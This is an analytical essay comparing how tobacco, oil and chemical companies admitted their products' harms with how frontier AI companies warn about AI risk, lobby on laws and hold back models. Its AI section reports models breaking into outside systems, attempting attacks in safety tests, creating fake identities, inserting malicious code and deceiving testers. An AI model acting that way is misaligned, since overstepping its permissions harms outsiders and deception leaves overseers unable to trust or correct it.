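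Acknowledging addiction now helped the company sell its products. Elias and his co-authors found that its scientists had privately concluded that people smoke partly for nicotine, but also because of habit, companionship, price and advertising. In public, both successor companies stressed nicotine, which they could supply in a new form, rather than advertising or low taxes, which governments could change at the companies' expense. Elias and his co-authors call the admission as opportunistic as the denial. The files they used run only to about 2006, so they cannot show what the companies' scientists thought when the smoke-free campaign began.

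Philip Morris International's sales figures for 2025 support both the company and its critics. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, smoke-free products brought in $16.9 billion, about 42% of revenue, and grew by 15%. The traditional business brought in $23.8 billion and grew by 2.5%. The traditional business may have grown because of higher prices rather than more cigarettes sold, but its revenue was still rising nine years after the company announced its smoke-free goal. Tobacco Tactics' *Philip Morris International* puts the company's share of the cigarette market outside China at about 23%. Edwards and Hoek (2026) conclude in *PMI's 2025 results for cigarette shipments debunk 'smoke-free world' rhetoric* that such results cast doubt on the company's claim to be transforming itself.

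The company gets two-fifths of its revenue from a new line of products, so it has changed more than its image. So far, though, it has kept selling cigarettes too.

### BP breaks with the oil industry

On 19 May 1997 John Browne, chief executive of British Petroleum (BP), gave a speech about global warming at Stanford University. According to the published text, *Climate Change Speech* (Browne, 1997), he said there was now "an effective consensus" among leading scientists that people were affecting the climate. He added that large uncertainties remained, but that BP was acting because the possibility of climate change "can't be ignored".

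This came a year after the UN's climate panel published its second report, and 17 years after the American Petroleum Institute's task force heard a forecast of catastrophic warming. BP was late relative to that forecast but well ahead of its competitors. The Los Angeles Times article *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry* quotes an unnamed industry figure saying of Browne, "He's out of the church."

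Browne promised to control BP's own emissions, pay for research and expand its solar business. By his figures, BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, but the total was about 95 million including the fuel and other products it sold. Even if BP had eliminated all the emissions from its wells and refineries, more than 90% of the total would have remained.

He openly told the audience that solar power would come in addition to oil and gas, "not instead of" them, and that rising demand for oil would be very profitable for efficient companies. Solar electricity then cost about twice as much as conventional power at times of peak demand, so it could not have replaced BP's oil income.

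BP met its first target for cutting its own emissions eight years early and then extended its efforts to the use of its products, according to *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*, a statement by Environmental Defense, a campaign group that worked with the company. Meanwhile, BP kept looking for new oil reserves in fierce competition with Shell and Exxon, according to DeSmog's *This is What Happened When Former BP Boss Lord Browne Called for Action on Climate Change* (2015).

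The speech improved BP's reputation with some environmentalists, though others called it greenwash. It also put the company in a better position to argue about policy. Browne preferred markets to "regulation alone", and BP was already helping the same campaign group design a voluntary emissions trading scheme. His admission was more useful to the public than Philip Morris's, because many oil companies still disputed the science and one of their largest competitors had now contradicted them.

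### "Use responsibly"

A brewer that tells people to drink responsibly makes a smaller admission. It concedes that drinking too much is harmful, but leaves customers to judge how much is too much. That advice may be enough for many drinkers. But a bookmaker that earns much of its money from people who cannot stop gambling would lose revenue if they all followed its advice to gamble responsibly, so it has reason to prefer a slogan to an automatic limit on losses.

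Cigarette makers ran similar campaigns aimed at teenagers. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, the industry's "youth smoking prevention" programmes were meant to head off regulation, and they either had no effect or increased smoking. The same paper describes a 1989 planning document in which strategists at a British company treated voluntary marketing codes as ineffective but useful for gaining access to ministers. This doesn't establish the motives of any brewer or bookmaker, which would require evidence from their own files.

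Philip Morris's response to its employees' suggestions is a good test of such a campaign. The company asked them for ways to reduce youth smoking and received at least 180 ideas between 1999 and 2002. McDaniel and Malone found in *What Is Our Story?* (2015) that it rewarded three: sponsoring a documentary about raising children, advertising a school course and sending leaflets to religious groups. These would have lost the company very few customers. It turned down a proposal to support a national minimum smoking age of 21, apparently because the idea was outside the programme's scope.

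### DuPont gives up CFCs

DuPont is the best evidence that an admission can lead to real change. In the mid-1970s the American chemical company had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were rising into the upper atmosphere and destroying the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation.

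DuPont's first response looked a lot like the tobacco industry's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that the company helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that the industries involved employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research" showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Critics could hold DuPont to that promise, although the company would decide which research was credible.

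The evidence weakened in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4%. DuPont stopped funding its work on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses in almost every case they tested, and in September 1986 the company endorsed international limits. It supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required countries to halve CFC production.

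DuPont still did not want to stop making CFCs altogether. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to do so, and in March its chairman refused, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Later that month an international panel, which included a DuPont scientist, reported that the northern hemisphere had lost 1.7 to 3% of its ozone. Three weeks after its refusal, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

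DuPont's managers maintained that they had simply followed the science, and the timing supports their account. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed company officials, argue that money made the decision much easier. After the United States restricted CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, American producers had more factories than they needed and could not raise prices. Substitutes were harder to make, so few competitors could supply them, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much. At five times the price, a producer's revenue would double even if customers bought 60% less.

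Customers would never have paid that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments everywhere to take CFCs off the market. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol rules, while European firms kept selling. Refrigerator makers could bear the higher price because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

The change was real even though profit motivated it. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) reports that DuPont committed more than $75 million to finding substitutes in 1988 and 1989, and that producers pooled their safety tests of the new chemicals. A company interested only in publicity could have praised the treaty and obstructed it at home.

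DuPont's support for regulation was inconsistent, however. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", a statement preserved by the Cry Wolf Project. A year later its executives were urging the government to move faster, and the United States set a deadline of the end of 1995. DuPont also fought limits on HCFCs, substitutes that did less damage to the ozone layer, because it hoped to meet up to 40% of future demand with them, but Congress imposed limits.

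### What separated change from business as usual

How early or frankly a company spoke did not determine what it did next. Browne was more candid about his plans than DuPont was, yet his company kept producing oil. DuPont stopped production, after fighting restrictions for more than a decade and refusing a direct request to stop.

The companies differed most clearly in whether they could earn more by giving up the dangerous product. DuPont expected higher margins from its substitutes once CFCs were gone. BP had only a small solar business whose electricity cost too much, and in 2000 Philip Morris had no replacement that smokers wanted. Philip Morris International's partial change fits this explanation, because the company began to change when it had other nicotine products that sold well. One clear success does not prove a rule, but these cases suggest that an admission alone is a poor predictor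 of what a company will do.

What the company promised to change also mattered. DuPont promised to stop making the chemical that did the damage. BP's first target covered its own operations but not the fuel it sold, and Philip Morris offered information about cigarettes while continuing to make them. Anyone can judge such a promise by how much of the harm would remain if the company kept it fully.

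Finally, governments turned DuPont's promise into an obligation for the whole industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted in April 1988 that the company had given no timetable for its phase-out. In 1990 the countries in the Montreal Protocol agreed to end production by 2000, so DuPont could not quietly postpone its exit and no competitor could take over the customers it gave up.

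## Where frontier AI companies do not fit the pattern

Philip Morris and DuPont denied for years that their products were dangerous before admitting it, whereas the leading AI developers gave their gravest warning early. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

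The signatories did the opposite of a doubt campaign by asking governments to act on a harm nobody had yet observed. Meta was the exception among the large developers, since Mark Zuckerberg did not sign.

### Warnings and unfavourable results

Later warnings were about specific dangers. In June 2026 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes their warning that the knowledge barriers keeping biological weapons out of reach "will meaningfully erode".

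In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI that automates AI research might improve faster than people can understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing it down. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

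The companies have published unflattering test results too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test that tempted a model to attack nearby security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, attempted such attacks in 56% of runs. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the figure does not describe normal use. The company also published it in a post about Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, which made no such attempts, so the comparison was good publicity for the new model.

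Government testers had less reason to present the models favorably. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Two of the actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

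### Predicted harms, divided experts and eager governments

Scientists have not reached the kind of agreement about AI and extinction that they had reached about smoking by 1964. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. An AI company that plays down this risk may agree with the half of respondents who put it at 5% or lower, and one that stresses the risk is not admitting to something its own research has established.

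Smaller versions of some predicted harms have now happened. In an August 2026 letter, members of Congress cited the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when they asked for public hearings with AI chief executives (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Such incidents show that models can act outside their instructions and damage outsiders, though not how likely a catastrophe is. The companies now have evidence of harm, which they could hide or disclose and which they did not have in 2023.

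The companies also contradict one another in public. AI developers compete openly over whose product is safer, which the cigarette makers had agreed not to do. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later it published its own position, in which Amodei stressed the danger of cyberattacks and biological attacks (Willison, 2026). Such disagreement makes a joint cover-up harder, because a rival may expose what one company wants to conceal. However, companies that disagree about open-weight models can still share an interest in avoiding audits.

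Governments are also more enthusiastic about AI than they ever were about cigarettes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers since 2022 that removing safety rules will make a country secure by helping it dominate AI. This enthusiasm does not count in the companies' favour, because a company whose government already wants to win the AI race has less need to cast doubt on the dangers. It can describe them frankly and still argue that a slower country would lose.

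### Four explanations for the warnings

The first explanation is that the people who warn about AI believe what they say. The list of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* offers some support. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. On that list, 267 people had signed anonymously, so they gain no publicity from signing, although they may still own shares in a company that benefits from looking responsible.

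Signing the statement also didn't commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories called for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and said competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. If one company pauses, its rivals take its customers and the technology advances anyway. So a sincere company might well keep going while asking for a rule that stops everyone, but an insincere company would do the same.

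Geoff Mulgan, a British writer on public policy, thinks the companies are partly advertising. In *The AI distraction playbook*, Mulgan (2026) argues that technology executives have to emphasise AI's transformative power to raise capital. A warning that a product could end civilisation suggests that the product is powerful. *Path to Astra* fits this reading in places, since it also reports that the model scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. But advertising explains warnings about capability much better than it explains disclosures about lost control. Few businesses want to buy an assistant that breaks into another company's computers, and the July disclosures brought demands for congressional hearings.

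Critics of the third kind suspect the companies of wanting rules that shut out rivals. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulation that would leave AI under the control of a few companies. Meta was giving its models away, so it stood to lose from such rules. Amodei's July position on open-weight models fits this suspicion better than California's SB 53, which applies its strictest duties only to the largest developers. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. That would protect Anthropic from imitators whether or not it improved safety, although Amodei also wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

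Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supports the last explanation, distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, he argues that AI executives direct attention to future threats, whereas cigarette makers asked for more research. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. By September the president of the European Commission was quoting the extinction statement and, moments later, praising voluntary rules the companies had designed. Mulgan also thinks talk of extinction diverts politicians from facial recognition, bias and copyright.

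The sequence suggests a cause but does not establish one. Kayser-Bril concedes that a secret agreement is unlikely and that the executives more probably saw that the story worked. He also cites a March 2023 letter whose signatories called for a pause and did not pause themselves, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis never signed it. The EU went on to adopt the AI Act, which includes rules on hiring, credit and policing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the link between fear and investment more simply, as two effects of ChatGPT's success. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could draw attention away from present harms.

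### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction argument on the public in three online survey experiments in 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate problems such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what each group read differed in content but not in tone.

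Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

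One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it may have been chance. In every group, participants thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

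These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about legislators. A survey participant can rate every danger highly, but a committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for software used in hiring. Participants also read some headlines once, whereas a legislator may hear the same warning for years from a chief executive whose company offers to help write the rules. Hoes was rightly cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

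*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that the warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open how they affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require counting hearings, bills and research grants before and after May 2023.

In the autumn of 2025 California enacted both SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and a law on companion chatbots, so a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm at once. At least some legislators have also resisted apocalyptic warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called such fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

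### Safety research as a reason to postpone rules

A company can also use its safety work to keep regulation light without distracting anyone. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu made in 2003 about file-sharing networks: some technologies help a company avoid existing law, and others help it change future law. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users' messages, but it also spares a company from having to hand them to investigators, because the company cannot read them.

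Yew and Judge's main example of changing future law is the testing of AI models. Developers describe their tests as rigorous enough to detect dangerous abilities, which supports letting them govern themselves, but they also call the science of testing "nascent", which supports delaying binding rules. More research then makes the tests look more authoritative, and the voluntary system continues. OpenAI used the word "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Amodei used it in a 2024 letter on SB 1047 as a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

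The two descriptions are compatible because a test can reliably detect some dangers and miss others. Anthropic also gave the amended SB 1047 qualified support, so in its case the argument did not amount to opposition. Yew and Judge say that a technique can protect the public and also serve as an argument against regulation, and that officials who look only at the protection will miss the second use. They do not claim that safety techniques fail or that the companies are insincere.

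Anthropic said in 2023 that its safety policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". By 2026 internal tests were disrupting products at Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the tests harder to dismiss as being for show. But the companies still write the standards. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework while that framework was delaying GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. That is a reasonable ground for revision, but a company could not revise a law on its own.

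### Models that the companies held back

Withholding a product that is ready to sell is better evidence of a company's concern than issuing a warning, because it can cost the company far more money.

OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra for weeks before releasing it. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and it held one large training run until 28 August. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. It later confirmed that Astra had these abilities, which meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the launch in early September, first to selected organisations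 and within days to paying customers, with the strongest hacking abilities reserved for trusted testers.

OpenAI gave up more with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that it was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

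That had a commercial cost, and no developer was legally required to do it. It also made commercial sense, because customers would not want an assistant that deceives them. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it lost perhaps two months of sales of an improved product. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered OpenAI's August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He also thought that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety staff had already left.

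Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, giving it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is also effective advertising. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear gain in finding them. The warning therefore had a real basis, though the publicity may have exaggerated the danger. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that redirected some requests to a weaker model.

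In August OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to swap roles. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Anthropic may have been right, but by then the British testers had traced most of their 19 incidents to an Anthropic model. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September the four biggest AI developers endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra 16 days later, which makes its endorsement more credible.

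### Positions on the California and New York laws

A company that believes its own warnings about AI has little reason to object in principle to the disclosure requirements in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although it may prefer one federal law to several state laws.

Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, days before the legislature's final vote. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom in August asking that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had already made such commitments, so the change would have left California little to enforce against it. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction but asked for improvements. Google did not endorse it.

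The RAISE Act met more resistance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad. The AI Alliance, a coalition whose members include Meta and IBM, paid for advertisements against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after bringing it closer to California's law, and OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support while asking for a federal standard.

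| Company | Warnings | Models held back | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 statement | Delayed GPT-6 Astra; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Wanted other commitments to count as compliance | Supported the final version; its president helps fund the network that opposed the law's co-author |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement and *Pacing the Frontier* | Restricted Mythos Preview; saw no need to pause in August 2026 | Endorsed it before the final vote | Called an early version too broad; supported the final one |
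| Google DeepMind | Hassabis signed the 2023 statement | No comparable public case | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Zuckerberg did not sign in 2023; its chief scientist signed *Pacing the Frontier* | No comparable public case | Called it a step in the right direction | Belongs to a coalition that advertised against it |

Anthropic has the best record on these two laws, and OpenAI made the most expensive decision about a product. Google's leaders have warned about AI but have not made a comparable sacrifice or endorsement. Of the four companies, Meta departs least from the historical pattern. In its social media trials, it has relied on the older argument that the evidence against its products is too weak.

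### The charge of hypocrisy

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published a letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The companies asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities access to defensive AI.

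Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the letter's signatories of lobbying against safeguards while asking for help with dangers they had helped to create. JB Branch, who leads the group's federal AI policy work, said that if the threat justified urgent government action, "then it is serious enough to demand binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability". He had a strong point about the letter's requests, because governments that followed them would spend public money on products that some of the signatories sell. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* also reports his complaint that the plan included no safeguards on AI development itself.

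The companies' best answer is that they had already asked for regulation, but some of their requests would require more of them than others. The June letter to Congress asked for a binding rule, but the rule would apply to sellers of synthetic DNA. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government to develop tools without saying who would have to use them. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 supports the companies' answer because that law binds Anthropic. Its draft federal bill, which leaked seven weeks after Branch spoke, weakens that support because it offered Congress less than the FRONTIER Act did.

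Branch's charge therefore fits some companies better than others, and it doesn't show that their warnings are false. A company can correctly predict a danger and still lobby to avoid paying for the remedy. Warnings also don't protect a company the way Philip Morris hoped its admission would. In November 2026 Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them developing systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Developers that have predicted such harms for three years will find it difficult to argue in court that the harms were unforeseeable.

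## How to recognise a doubt campaign before internal documents surface

The most damaging findings about the cigarette makers and Meta rest on internal documents that were leaked or released through lawsuits. Far fewer such documents have come out about OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the pending lawsuits may take years to produce more. For now, regulators and researchers have to judge these companies mostly from published material, and some methods of doing so are much more likely than others to make an honest campaign look deceitful.

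### ExxonMobil's private and public statements

The ExxonMobil case is a useful standard of proof because researchers could compare the company's private documents with its public ones. After journalists published internal files on its early climate research, ExxonMobil accused them of cherry-picking and issued a challenge: "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the challenge in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* and examined 187 documents: 32 internal files, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications such as speeches and conference papers, and 36 paid advertisements in the New York Times that looked like opinion articles.

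They classified every document on the same scale, according to whether its writers acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, doubted it, did both or took no position. Because early doubt could be honest, they treated doubt that the planet was warming as reasonable until 1990 and doubt that people were the cause as reasonable until 1995, the years in which the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

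Of the documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal files acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertisements did, while 81% expressed doubt. To check the coding, both researchers independently classified 36 randomly chosen documents. They agreed on 93% of individual passages and 89% of overall positions, but they had designed the scale together, so they could still have made the same mistakes.

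The figure for internal files depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without it, 11 of the 18 internal files that took a position (61%) count as mixed, and only three plainly acknowledged human-caused warming. Exxon's scientists had told managers that warming was likely and that the models were uncertain. The advertisements presented the uncertainty to the public but left out the warning, much as the American Petroleum Institute's booklet had in 1980.

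Vijay Swarup, a vice president of ExxonMobil, objected that the study covered only a small share of the company's advertisements and treated Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, as one company. Both objections had some merit. Supran and Oreskes (2020) searched more widely for *Addendum to ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* and found more climate advertisements. With these included, the share expressing doubt between 1989 and 2004 fell from 81% to 72%, and the share across all years was 51%. The advertisements still contrasted with the internal files, but the original 81% was too high.

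The complaint about the merger matters more, because the internal files came mostly from Exxon, while Mobil placed the advertisements that ran before the companies merged in 1999. One company's files cannot show what another knew. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered with a 1983 Mobil report that described possible warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C if carbon dioxide doubled, along with "considerable scientific uncertainty". A primer that Mobil helped write for an industry coalition in 1995 is better evidence, because it rejected the climate contrarians' arguments as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil told readers in an advertisement that "the science is not conclusive".

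Much of this comparison did not require leaked documents, because the peer-reviewed publications were available all along. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, they contradicted the company's advertisements. Researchers could do the same for an AI company by comparing its technical reports on a particular harm with its advertisements and letters to legislators. Tran and colleagues have already collected comments to US regulators, which would provide some of the public statements needed.

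The hardest step would be allowing for reasonable doubt. No body comparable to the UN's climate panel has settled when it became unreasonable to doubt that chatbots make people lonelier, or that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Researchers would have to choose the dates themselves, and a critic of the industry would probably choose earlier ones than its defenders.

### Checklists from public health

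Public health researchers have tried to use the tobacco files to build a guide for recognising similar campaigns elsewhere. In *The Policy Dystopia Model*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore sorted the industry conduct described in 65 papers on tobacco taxes and marketing rules into arguments and actions. The companies argued that a proposed rule would destroy jobs, help smugglers, break trade agreements and burden the poor, while doing little for health. The model is named after this prediction of a ruined future. To spread it, the companies built coalitions, produced and suppressed information, tried to influence officials directly, went to court and, in some cases, took part in smuggling themselves.

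Researchers can apply the model using only public material. *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* did this for two Scottish consultations on limiting promotions of unhealthy food. They could sort AI companies' replies to a consultation in the same way.

In *The Science for Profit Model*, Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) focused on how companies influence science and its use in policy. From 68 sources, they identified eight industries that had repeatedly tried to do so. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* then applied their model to this research foundation, which Philip Morris International funded, and recommended testing the model on more cases.

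These models are good guides to where to look, but neither study gives an error rate. The researchers built the models from cases where they already suspected or knew of misconduct, so the results show which tactics such companies use, but not how often honest companies use the same ones. For example, the tobacco model lists 36 sources for gaining access to officials and 25 for hiding the industry's link to a piece of information. Both tactics were clearly common in the tobacco industry, but almost every lobby seeks access to officials, while far fewer have any reason to hide who paid for a study.

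### What experts and news reports can add

Experts sometimes know of conduct that never reaches a public record. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or steering the discussion towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine information management. Seven mentioned influence over the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies.

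These numbers measure how widely the experts shared a concern, not how often companies acted in these ways or whether the companies misled anyone. When an expert describes seeing a company persuade legislators to drop a rule, the company may have deceived the legislators or made a good argument.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to count such conduct from public sources. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and develop a list of 27 mechanisms by which an industry might capture its regulators. The mechanisms fall into five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate.

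The team then looked for the mechanisms in 100 news articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. To select these, the team narrowed 24,629 search results to 683 Reuters articles with relevant words in their titles, judged 181 of them suitable from their titles, and sampled 75.

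The articles contained 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common categories were influence over knowledge and debate, and evasion of the law. Evasion covers ignoring laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour, or stretching their meaning. Including it was useful because earlier research on capture usually focused on information and policymaking.

The team also found arguments that justified such conduct in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), appeals to the national interest, and appeals to competitiveness (12).

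The 249 instances are weak evidence of how much capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure its extent. They chose articles for their relevance to AI regulation, and the results differed greatly by source. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but 3% of those from Reuters. Moves between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Journalists also report unusual conduct more readily than routine conduct, so even a random sample of news would give a distorted picture of what companies do.

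The labels were hard to apply consistently. Two people read each article independently, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They shared at least one mechanism in another 44 and none in 35. Having no overlap in a third of the articles is a serious weakness, even though perfect agreement was unlikely with 27 options. The pairs then discussed their differences and dropped labels they could not agree on. One annotator had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, but the team removed that label after deciding that coercion required an explicit threat.

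Some labels also imply bad faith. The team defined "playing victim" as publicly complaining of unfair rules, which would include justified complaints. More importantly for identifying doubt campaigns, none of the four leading arguments involves denying that AI causes harm. A company can complain about red tape without knowing of any danger to hide.

### The objection that campaigners do the same

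Snowdon (2025), in *The Corporate Playbook*, argues that lists of industry tactics cannot distinguish dishonest companies from anyone else in politics. Snowdon works at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. He points to a review of 35 papers on the political tactics of "unhealthy" industries, none of which included a harmless industry for comparison. When researchers looked at other industries, they found the same tactics among makers of medicines and baby formula. He suspects that any company would use them under similar political pressure.

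Snowdon uses health campaigners as his comparison group. Before England banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2007, the pressure group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) lobbied politicians, commissioned research, built a coalition and worked with officials. It also tried to split pubs and hotels from the tobacco industry, and worked with a law firm to threaten their owners with legal action. By Snowdon's count, ASH's campaign clearly used five of the six strategies on a standard list of tobacco tactics, with financial incentives the possible exception.

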